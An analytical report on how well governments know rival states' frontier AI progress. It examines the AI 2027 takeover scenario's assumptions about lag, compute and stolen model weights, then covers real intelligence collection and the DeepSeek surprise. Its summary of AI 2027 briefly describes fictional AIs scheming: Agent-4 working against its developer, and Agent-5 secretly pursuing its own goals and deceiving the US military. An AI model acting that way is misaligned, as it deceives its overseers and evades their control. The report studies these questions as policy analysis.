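# What Intelligence Agencies Know About Rival Nations' Frontier AI Progress

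## What do takeover scenarios assume governments know about a rival's AI?

Technical intelligence is the work of trying to find out what a foreign state can build and how well it works. It has traditionally covered missiles, submarines and nuclear tests, and now also covers frontier AI models. RAND, an American research institute, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. American and Chinese companies build most of them. Each government has reasons to ask how close the other country's companies are to its own, what they have not released, and whether they have stolen anything. Both keep most of the answers secret. The public information is mainly about what the United States knows about China, and less is public about what China knows about the United States.

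Takeover scenarios are detailed stories, usually meant as forecasts, of how AI systems might slip out of human control. How well governments know a rival's AI matters a great deal in these stories, because they choose between racing and slowing down according to what they believe about the other side. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is told month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered it as a prediction rather than as advice. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

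### What each side knows as the story goes on

AI 2027 invents two companies, OpenBrain as the leading American developer and DeepCent as the leading Chinese one. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it at the end of 2025. By the middle of 2026, DeepCent trails by about six months, and China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that companies use to train and run models. In the short summary, China "knows they are falling behind", largely because it lacks compute. The General Secretary responds by pulling the country's AI research together and sending over 80 per cent of new chips to one site, a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

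China also has spies inside OpenBrain. For years they have passed on algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or better. Now Beijing wants the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model. According to a RAND report on algorithmic secrets, a company can keep weights on secured servers, but its insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In the story, the Chinese planners think they can steal the weights perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they have to decide which model is worth stealing.

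In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 that triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and the company keeps it in-house. About 200 staff and 50 officials know what it can do, as do Chinese spies. In February the company briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese leadership then orders its agents to steal the model. An AI system that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer, the company's leaders tell the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The President responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

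In AI 2027, the Americans have caught the last Chinese spy by August, but the spy has already sent home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The Chinese project, DeepCent, is now two months behind. Its AIs speed up its research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for the Americans. In September the safety team at OpenBrain, the American company, finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and argues for shelving it. Opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, and they repeat this in October before a joint committee of company and government representatives. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario has a separate ending for each outcome. If the committee votes to continue, the gap is three months in November, China offers large concessions for a pause, and the President turns them down because America is winning. If it votes to slow down, the two projects have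 AIs of similar ability by December.

This plot depends on governments knowing how far the rival trails, how much compute it has, what it has built without releasing, and whether someone has taken model weights and who has them now. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend some of these assumptions much better than others.

### How many months behind

The public lag between two countries' AI is the number of months between one country's release of a model and the other's release of an equally capable one. The internal lag is the same interval measured between the best models each side has built, released or not. The internal lag is the one that matters for a decision about slowing down, and it is much harder to observe.

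AI 2027 argues for a figure in only one place, a footnote to its estimate that China trails by six months in mid-2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 was competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out in December 2024. The public lag was therefore about a month. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and so had a model with something like R1's ability well before the launch. This seems right, but it accounts only for OpenAI's work before release. DeepSeek presumably also had R1, or something close to it, for a while before January, and nobody outside the company could say for how long. An American agency repeating the exercise could ask OpenAI for its dates but would still be guessing at DeepSeek's.

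The October vote depends on the size of the lag. The executives argue against shelving Agent-4 because a slowdown would lose a two-month lead, and in the slowdown ending that is roughly what happens. Had the true gap been six months, OpenBrain could have done the same safety work and still been ahead. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of the lag that is accurate to within a couple of months.

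It is hard to see where the committee gets an estimate of how far behind DeepCent is. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects Chinese developers to share their methods freely while they are well behind, because they have little to hide and much to gain. He expects that to change after the theft, when DeepCent starts to isolate and watch its staff. His estimate of the number of people leaking to the Americans from inside the Chinese project falls to zero by May 2027. The statements that DeepCent is two months behind come later, in August, September and October. An intercepted message or a defector might have supplied the number, but the scenario mentions neither.

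The figure is also easier to state in the story than in reality, because the story has one Chinese project to measure. *Red Lines*, an American assessment of Chinese AI published in June 2026, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. All of these systems are open-weight models, so outsiders can download and test them directly. Those tests help estimate the public lag, but they don't directly show what the companies have not yet released.

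### How much compute

The scenario's most careful estimates are of compute, which has its own supplement. A footnote shows the calculation behind China's forecast total of 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used here as a unit of compute). The forecast increase consists of 800,000 from Huawei's domestic chips, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. Smuggled chips, which a foreign government would find hardest to count, therefore make up 30 per cent of the year's growth.

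AI 2027 places 40 per cent of China's AI compute in the zone at Tianwan in February 2027, or 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. In August the zone holds 60 per cent, or 5 million drawing 4 gigawatts. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute by then, so the zone would have about 6 per cent. The short summary of AI 2027 gives 10 per cent for the zone alone, a figure that fits the national total better.

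Several American decisions depend on these numbers. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead comes under threat. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, against 10 for DeepCent. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, which would require knowing where they are. In the slowdown ending, the President carries out the merger, and the resulting fivefold compute advantage lets OpenBrain regain its lost lead. Relying on that advantage would be much riskier if China had a few million uncounted chips.

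The only explanation of how a government would know is a remark, in a passage on possible treaties, that "major datacenters are hard to miss". This is plausible for a 4-gigawatt site beside a nuclear power station, but less so for the rest of China's compute, much of which the scenario places in small clusters scattered over the country.

### Models nobody has released

In AI 2027, China's choice of when to steal OpenBrain's AI depends on knowing which models the company has not made public. Chinese leaders consider taking Agent-1 but wait for a better model. They order the theft once they understand the importance of Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released or announced. Without a source inside the company, they would have had to judge OpenBrain by its public products, which by then lag well behind the models it uses internally.

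Dean defends this assumption by suggesting that the knowledge might travel through spies. He supposes that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with privileged access at the leading American company are compromised, a rate based roughly on the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme. He assumes the rate peaks at 1 per cent in 2026, which is some 20 of around 2,000 such employees. He assumes the same peak rate for the Chinese project, whose staff grows about fivefold from 200, which gives perhaps ten people. Security professionals he polled at workshops leaned towards thinking the American project was more likely than the Chinese one to contain foreign spies. His figures are guesses with some historical basis, and he describes his predictions as highly uncertain.

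The story has no equivalent account of what Americans know about DeepCent's unreleased systems after the spring of 2027. It gives the speed of DeepCent's internal AI research as a rounded multiplier, but in a passage about China, and it is unclear whether anyone in Washington knows the figure. The White House's fear of losing its lead and its later refusal of a treaty both presuppose that it has a similar estimate.

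Elsewhere in AI 2027, unreleased models are hard for outsiders to see. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company takes deployment to mean external release, so the British government does not know about Agent-3 in May 2027. It gets a limited look in August. The American public learns of Agent-4 only through a leak in October. By then even the White House, which gets briefings and has officials cleared into the project, has spent a year being surprised by how fast American AI is moving. It seems odd that the same officials are so sure about DeepCent.

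In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-5 is secretly pursuing its own goals. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each government then gets its information about the other from an AI it cannot check.

### Stolen weights

The theft of Agent-2 sets off more decisions than any other event in the story. Because the White House learns of it, military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team, the President orders sabotage, and the sense of an arms race grows stronger. The story assumes that someone notices the theft and that attribution (establishing who carried out an intrusion) is quick and confident.

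The scenario and its supplement differ on how soon the US would notice the theft. The main text gives no interval, though the scene reads as if the alarm came within hours, and a box on the theft has the active part of the operation finished in under two hours. In the supplement, Dean expects the US government to find out "within a month", which is about as long as DeepCent needs to get the stolen model running efficiently. The box also describes thieves who move fast and make little effort to stay hidden, yet fool the live monitoring or switch it off. It doesn't explain how a traffic monitor then catches the transfer. The supplement's security levels don't measure detection either. They grade how likely a company is to stop a given attacker from getting the weights, not how likely it is to know afterwards that it failed.

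AI 2027 covers attribution in one sentence. The theft looks like the work of a state, and the retaliation targets DeepCent. But a box in the scenario adds that Russia is trying to steal the same model at the same time, and fails only because it started too late and had infiltrated the wrong places. A state-level operation would therefore fit two suspects, and the story does not show how the White House rules one out. It also treats OpenBrain and China as the only holders of Agent-2, without raising the possibility that a thief might pass the file on or that a second thief might have taken it unobserved.

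After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections, so that a second attempt of the same kind would take over three months. AI 2027 concedes that this would not be enough against a top-priority operation, which it puts at a billion dollars and a thousand specialists. But a footnote says that American agencies, with inspections of the data centres and their espionage network on high alert, are "confident" they would know in advance if China were preparing one. The warning would presumably have to come from sources in the Chinese security services, since by Dean's count the leaks from DeepCent stop that same month. If officials doubted they would get this warning, they would have to assume that Agent-3 and Agent-4 might already be in Chinese hands, and they could no longer rely on their estimate of China's lag.

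A rival could also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain distills its own Agent-3 to make a cheaper version for the public, but the scenario does not treat distillation by a rival as a threat. A rival that did this through an ordinary customer account would not set off an alarm designed to detect large file transfers, and it is unclear whether real defenders would notice even a large transfer.

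### Other scenarios, and a sceptical reply

*Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also places the arrival of general AI around 2027. On intelligence, it is concerned only with spying on American laboratories. Aschenbrenner argues that these laboratories measure their security against other start-ups, can barely keep out amateur hackers, and will have to face the full effort of China's Ministry of State Security. He thinks protecting algorithmic secrets is more urgent than protecting model weights, because companies are developing the key ideas now and the weights that matter do not exist yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues share this view of the laboratories, but in their scenario China steals from them and the United States has a clear view of what China is doing.

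*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on a series of war games in which people played companies and governments in an AI race. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. Players with only public information were likely to have a limited or mistaken idea of what was happening. Such games show what players find plausible, but they are weak evidence of what intelligence agencies can do. *AI 2027* was based partly on similar exercises, but its characters are better informed.

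Sceptics question whether there is a close race at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a crash American programme to build superintelligence makes sense only on the assumption that rivals are racing too, and that espionage would undermine it anyway, since rivals who can steal the results will keep pace. On this view, the theft of Agent-2 is a reason not to have raced. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a tight race may take risks they would otherwise refuse. It proposes more intelligence work: monitoring the electricity use of data centres, tracking chip smuggling and the effect of export controls, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

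Some strategists propose that the great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, which would require even more from intelligence agencies than Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario does. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this works only if each side can see the other's development clearly and act on what it sees before a rival gains a decisive advantage. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the Americans know in 2027 who has Agent-2 and roughly where it is running, but their cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage because DeepCent has cut the zone off from outside networks.

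## How do intelligence agencies gather information on foreign AI developers?

AI 2027 leaves open how its officials learn about the rival project. Real agencies can read what a developer publishes, recruit someone who works there, intercept its messages, photograph its buildings from orbit, buy data about it, and test the models it releases. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American agencies and publishes their joint assessments. China's nearest counterpart to the CIA is the Ministry of State Security.

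### Why AI is harder to watch than missiles

In 1964 the CIA was already worried about Soviet AI research, and it noticed that Soviet researchers were using machine learning to judge quickly how serious a burn was, as Mulligan recalls in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). But intelligence agencies developed most of their technical methods to track weapons, which are easier to observe because a missile has to fly before its owners can rely on it and a warship has to leave port. This presumably helped ODNI, in its public Annual Threat Assessment (2025), to estimate the range of China's DF-27 missile at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and to report that the country's third aircraft carrier had begun sea trials.

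A developer never has to run a language model in public. It trains the model in a data centre that looks much the same from outside whatever is running there, and its staff may use the model for months before anyone else sees it. No single measurement of a model corresponds to a missile's range. Performance depends on the task and on the tools and time the model has, so even someone with a copy has to run many tests.

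Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, whereas armed forces and state design bureaus held it for missiles. At the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington on 8 September 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that competing with China requires different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information lies outside government and military systems (MeriTalk, *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*). A source in a Chinese ministry might know what the ministry has asked companies to do and what they have reported back, but probably wouldn't know how well a company's next model works, and the ministry might not know either.

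### What each kind of collection can show

Open-source intelligence draws on material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as research papers, job advertisements, company filings and speeches. It is good at showing who is working on what. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for example, monitor Chinese AI mainly through Chinese-language material. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) told senators that CSET had highlighted ten major Chinese efforts to reach human-level general AI through large language models in July 2022, four months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But developers choose what to publish. A paper can leave out a failed training run, or a method the company would rather keep secret, and the reader has no way to tell.

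A human source can report things a company has not made public, such as a delayed release, a quarrel over safety, or what managers have promised the government. Harold Nicholson, who taught at the CIA, sold Moscow the names of the agency's trainees, which no outsider could have learned from public documents. But each source sees only part of an organisation. An engineer who prepares training data may not know how the finished model performed. Recruiting a source also takes a long time, and a report about a model may be out of date by the time it arrives.

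Agencies can intercept private communications and hack into systems to steal files. ODNI's 2025 assessment covered Salt Typhoon, a Chinese compromise of American telecommunications networks. Such access can expose who calls whom and what they say, but it would tell a foreign government less about an AI company's technical work, which staff mostly discuss on internal systems. Intercepted messages also show only what the sender believes or wants the recipient to believe. An executive who tells an investor that his model has caught up with the Americans may be wrong, or may be exaggerating to raise money.

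Satellite images can show where a data centre is, how fast it is growing, and what power and cooling equipment it has. But even at a site as conspicuous as the Tianwan data centre in the AI 2027 scenario, they would not show which chips were inside, or whether those chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Agencies also buy data. Trade records might show which firm imported a shipment of servers, and phone-location records might show how many people work night shifts at a new site. American officials treat such purchases as part of open-source intelligence. Vendors' data can be very revealing once analysts combine it with other data, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), which the Chinese state news agency based on a New York Times report. In November 2026, news outlets reported that intruders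 had broken into a system that the CIA and ODNI use for this analysis. Officials said the intruders had not reached classified material, but they may have learned something about what American analysts were looking at, depending on what they took. Bought records also have gaps, since chip smugglers try to stay out of them.

Testing gives the most direct evidence about a model that a company has released. An agency can download an open-weight model, give it the same tasks as American models, and inspect its design. When the investor Kai-Fu Lee launched the language model Yi in 2023, outsiders soon found that it used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA model without acknowledging it. In the United States, CAISI does this testing, though it is part of a standards institute and not an intelligence agency. Tests reveal little about how much compute the developer used or any better model it has not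 released.

### Chinese companies as open targets

Ellis went further in the same speech, saying that the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China, including Chinese companies, and that firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 citing the New York Times, reports his view that China differs from past rivals because the competition with it is economic. The valuable information, in this view, is in the private sector, or the nearest thing China has to one. Western officials add that China under the Communist Party has no business community as independent as the American one.

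Earlier administrations had generally tried to separate spying for defence and foreign policy, which they considered acceptable, from spying for economic gain, which they condemned. The Obama administration regularly denounced Chinese hacking of American companies, and in 2015 it signed an agreement with Beijing that neither side would engage in economic espionage. Washington later accused China of breaking it. American officials had long admitted, though usually only in private, that the line was hard to draw. Ellis said after his speech that the agency had always collected such information in one way or another, but that it now wants to know about more than tanks, missiles and submarines.

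It is therefore unclear how much has changed in practice. Much depends on who receives the information. Stealing a Chinese developer's test results to tell the President how far along the developer is would fit the old rule fairly well, but passing its methods to an American competitor would not. Ellis told Axios in May 2025 that the CIA's new leadership wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). This could mean warning companies about thefts and advising the government on export controls. It could also mean something closer to giving companies stolen technology, as the United States accuses China of doing.

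The timing made the speech more provocative. On the same day, the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency, CISA, publicly accused leading Chinese AI companies of using distillation to steal trade secrets on an industrial scale. Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit that month, and CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) described rising tensions before the visit.

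On 11 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded by accusing the United States of "bandit logic" and of a double standard, since Washington had long complained of intelligence theft by its trading partners. The spokesperson demanded that the United States stop all espionage against China and Chinese companies. The ministry also threatened severe punishment under laws including the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). An engineer in a Chinese laboratory considering talking to the Americans would have good reason to take this threat seriously. The speech may have made the CIA's work harder in this respect by officially confirming to Chinese companies that they were targets.

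### What the agencies have said about Chinese AI

The Annual Threat Assessment publicly summarizes the joint views of the American agencies, so it is the best place to look for their view of Chinese AI. The 2025 edition appeared in March, two months after DeepSeek released R1. ODNI judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". It described a boom in generative AI with many Chinese models, and called Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. It expected that the Chinese military would probably use language models to create fake news and imitate people online.

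ODNI's China chapter does not name any AI laboratories or estimate how many months China lags in AI. It is more exact about other technologies. It puts China's share of the world's capacity for older types of logic chip at 39.3 per cent, and explains which lithography machines Chinese factories were using to make more advanced chips. Its most confident judgement about AI concerns China's ambition, which could be discovered with little or no spying because the Chinese government published its goals in a 2017 plan.

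Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and that the agencies now treated it as a factor in the other threats. The part on China, however, is no more specific. In passages quoted by Defense One, the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They attributed China's progress in spreading AI to its talent pool, data, government money and foreign partnerships, all of which were already public knowledge. In the foreword, ODNI (2026) named AI and quantum computing as technologies likely to have a significant impact on national security.

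Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, summarised the assessment for the House Intelligence Committee on 19 March 2026. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said that China was the most capable competitor in AI and aimed to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. She also forecast that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but she gave no comparable number for AI.

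The lack of a public estimate in months is weak evidence about what the agencies know. Their public assessments leave out whatever might expose a source, so a classified version could contain an estimate. The agencies do publish numbers on missiles and chips. They may have a figure for AI that they consider too sensitive to release, or they may not have one they trust.

Some officials have been franker about the gaps. At the January 2025 confirmation hearing of John Ratcliffe, now the CIA's director, Senator Mark Warner said he was particularly worried about the agencies' ability to monitor advances in technology, which he said they had historically not done (The Washington Times, 2025). Ratcliffe said the agency should focus mainly on the Chinese Communist Party. In a memo quoted in Fox News' *China poses a ‘geopolitical risk’, GOP senator argues*, he called technology "another top priority".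 That March he told the House committee that China was a "hard target" and that collection against it had been lacking, primarily in human sources (The Washington Times, 2025). Ratcliffe was criticising the previous administration, so he had a political reason to make its collection sound bad, but Warner, who belongs to the other party, had a similar complaint.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, the CIA director said his priorities were the same eighteen months into the job. He has also reorganised the agency's technology work and opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, according to Matishak, a reporter for The Record. The office could help the CIA learn about foreign AI, because American developers hire from the same pool of researchers as Chinese ones and can see suspicious use of their own products. Ellis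 said in September that the CIA was taking on its largest class of officers in 20 years for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits spies, and that he wanted a more technical workforce within five years. The class covers every subject, so its size doesn't show how many of the new officers will work on AI.

### The case for open sources

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material before they joined CSET. In their 2023 comments to the Senate forum, they complained that the United States hardly uses this method. Colleagues had argued that America was far enough ahead in AI to slow down for safety. Hannas and Chang replied that nobody could say how long the lead would last because "we lack the means to know". They called this the calibration problem: how fast a country should move, and how much risk it should accept, depends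 partly on how fast its rival is moving.

Hannas and Chang argued that most of the missing information is public. They wrote that specialists in both countries put the share of science and technology intelligence that comes from open sources at 85 per cent. Yet American agencies treat such material as an aid to secret collection and spend little on it. In 2013 a national commission found that the agencies mostly ignored rivals' non-military research and that their preference for classified channels kept them from the most useful source on it. Hannas and Chang said that neither problem had improved in the ten years since.

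China does the same work on a far larger scale. Since 1956 it has run a network, separate from its secret services, that follows foreign science entirely through open sources and reports to the officials who make technology policy. Hannas and Chang estimated its staff at about 100,000. They thought the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills and knowledge to follow Chinese science and technology. They wanted a national centre to follow foreign work in AI and other fields, and noted that Senator Bennet had introduced a similar bill. Congressional committees liked the idea but could not agree on who should own the centre.

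The 85 per cent figure comes with no account of how it was measured. It also covers science and technology in general, so it could be true of published physics and badly wrong for a company's unreleased model. The staff comparison is uneven because the 100,000 are the workers of an entire information system, presumably including people who run databases and journals, while the 100 are specialised analysts. Hannas and Chang were also arguing for more money for their own profession. But they seem right about the basic neglect, and DeepSeek's R1, which came out a little over a year later, made their doubts about the American lead look reasonable. After its release, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* also called for more intelligence on technology and economics, though it is unclear how much the agencies had known beforehand.

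The main limit of open-source collection is that it depends on foreign developers continuing to publish. Chinese developers currently release papers and model weights that American developers would often keep private. Dean expects this to last only while the Chinese developers are well behind. If that is correct, agencies will learn less from open sources as the gap narrows, when governments would most want to know its size.

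China also goes beyond open sources. In July 2026, former American officials told the House Intelligence Committee that China would use a range of techniques to steal AI technology from American companies, and that the agencies needed to devote more resources to protecting them (Defense One, 2026).

### The case for human sources

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, made the case for human sources in the March 2026 issue of the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He wrote in a personal capacity, mostly about what officers should do, and made few claims about what they are doing now. He expects AI to make technical collection cheap enough for many states to have it, which would make a well-placed person more valuable by comparison. He also expects AI to produce a great deal of false material. An officer who has tested a source's reliability over years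 can then help to confirm or reject what the technical systems collect.

Mulligan thinks the CIA is likely to miss intelligence on foreign AI because its officers won't recognise it. Any officer knows to report news about terrorism or the Chinese military, but one who overhears a remark about chip-making lithography may not see why it matters, and headquarters can only request information it already knows it needs. His list of useful subjects includes the performance of frontier models, their security, evasion of export controls, and incidents in which developers lose control of a system. Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet about several of these. He proposes basic AI training for all officers, with regular updates on what analysts want to know, and says headquarters can supply the deeper expertise.

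He also thinks that people who work on AI may have unusual reasons to talk. Recruiters traditionally appeal to money, ideology, compromise or ego. He writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that some consider the contest between America and China trivial compared with the danger from AI itself. They would need to hear that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. But he gives no example of anyone who has been won over this way, and an engineer worried about the dangers might not find the American record persuasive.

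Mulligan describes serious practical obstacles. Cameras outside officers' homes and in stations already record where they go, and AI lets a security service search those recordings for suspicious patterns, including recordings from long before and after a meeting. He concludes that officers will need better cover and that more of them should work without diplomatic posts. *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*, in China's state-run Global Times, cited a claim by the Ministry of State Security that the CIA's networks in China had suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years. The ministry would want potential spies to believe this whether or not it was true, but Ratcliffe's own remark about human collection suggests that the CIA had few good sources in China in early 2025.

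Fabrication is a particular problem for intelligence on AI. Someone with a plausible job title can now use a language model to invent a career, colleagues and a steady supply of reports, and Mulligan warns that this makes false sources more common and harder to catch. A person claiming to work at a Chinese laboratory could easily make up test scores for an unreleased model. An officer who knows too little to recognise a real report would struggle to spot the fake, and the best check, comparing the scores with the model itself, isn't possible until the company releases it.

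## Did US agencies see DeepSeek and its successors coming?

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was the closest thing to a public test of US intelligence on foreign AI. Few people in Washington had heard of the company, and a week later the President was commenting on it. The test is flawed because anything the agencies wrote about DeepSeek beforehand remains secret, so outsiders have to judge by what was public at the time and how officials behaved afterwards.

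### What outsiders could see before R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was buying Nvidia chips by the thousand as early as 2021 and started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Gregory Allen (2025) told the House science committee in his testimony, *DeepSeek*, that the company "did not come out of nowhere" and pointed out that trading firms of this kind often run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster.

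Chinese journalists profiled DeepSeek in its first year. According to The Cipher Brief, their profiles covered its aim of building human-level general AI and its 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had also published several pieces on DeepSeek's abilities before the surprise, though The Cipher Brief gives no dates for them. Someone who read Chinese and followed the industry could therefore have known by the end of 2023 that DeepSeek was a serious attempt at general AI, but not that it would succeed. CSET had counted ten large Chinese efforts of this kind the year before, so ambition alone did not make DeepSeek stand out.

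Better evidence came in mid-2024. By Liang's account, DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war that drew in ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In July he explained his strategy at length to the Chinese technology site 36Kr. As Mok summarises it, he thought Chinese companies had got used to following others and lacked confidence more than money. The interview was public six months before R1, but most Western readers missed it. Allen wrote in March 2025 that six months earlier few people in the West apart from "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of DeepSeek.

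Some people in the American military began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code onto their workstations in autumn 2024, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Its source, one unnamed person, said the Defense Department's security teams raised no concern because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. The Cipher Brief says the same staff used the chatbot, and infers that some national security practitioners knew of DeepSeek's abilities early enough to want to see them. The Bloomberg report does little to support this. The staff may have known only that the code was free and useful, and the people responsible for vetting it did not know where it came from. The chatbot use that alarmed officials, with work computers connecting to servers in China, came in late January 2025.

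In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 as an open-weight model, along with a technical report on its training, and outsiders could see that the company was within months of the frontier. V3 did not yet reason at length before answering, the way OpenAI's o1 did. Whether and how soon DeepSeek could add this ability was the one important thing outsiders would have struggled to learn without a source in the company.

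DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Liang attended a State Council meeting with Premier Li Qiang that day, so the Chinese leadership had noticed him by then. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, Goodrich (2025) thinks the date may have been a coincidence and notes that the Western media took nearly a week to catch up. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value that day.

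### How surprised was Washington?

The new administration seemed unprepared for DeepSeek's rise. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, inferred from such remarks that the President's team had not expected it. On 28 January the White House was still looking into what the release meant for national security. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, claimed at her first briefing that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025).

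Pentagon staff had been using DeepSeek's chatbot for at least two days when the department's IT agency moved to block the website. Some could still reach it the next day. Thousands of others were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to its chief executive. Some of the services had general guidance on generative AI, but the department had no common policy on Chinese models.

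This is all weak evidence of what the intelligence agencies knew. The administration was a week old. The President's remarks don't reveal what was in his briefings, and Leavitt had a political reason to blame the previous administration for China's progress. The confusion at the Pentagon was a failure of computer security. The Cipher Brief claims more broadly that senior policymakers from both administrations said they were surprised, but it names none of them.

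Katrina Mulligan, whose job at OpenAI is to bring the company closer to the military and intelligence agencies, is a better witness because she described a particular conversation. She told a Washington conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials, including some on the National Security Council and at the Department of Energy, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Her team told them that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek arrived five months later, and she called it a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government (The Washington Times (2025)).

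OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate. Counting back five months from R1 puts the conversation in about August 2024, so the first rival to match OpenAI's reasoning breakthrough appeared within the four to six months the company had given. But Katrina Mulligan said that OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. Officials who heard the estimate would presumably have thought of another American company and placed China further back. Goodrich recalls that Americans thought they had a two-year lead over their Chinese rivals, which after R1 seemed more like three to six months, though he doesn't say which Americans. Mulligan knew only at second hand how the government felt, and OpenAI has something to gain when officials worry about Chinese competition, but her account fits the others.

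Even if US officials were not familiar with DeepSeek itself, they had expected Chinese companies to try to catch up and had acted on that expectation. Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI, says that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide the competition with China. They spent the next two years putting chip export controls in place (ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*).

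Some specialists were not surprised by R1. A former OpenAI employee told ChinaTalk that he had spent months arguing with people who thought o1 must rely on an elaborate secret method. He knew that it was basically reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An agency that understood this in autumn 2024 could have worked out that any competent laboratory with enough chips might replicate o1 fairly soon, but the people who understood it were working for American companies.

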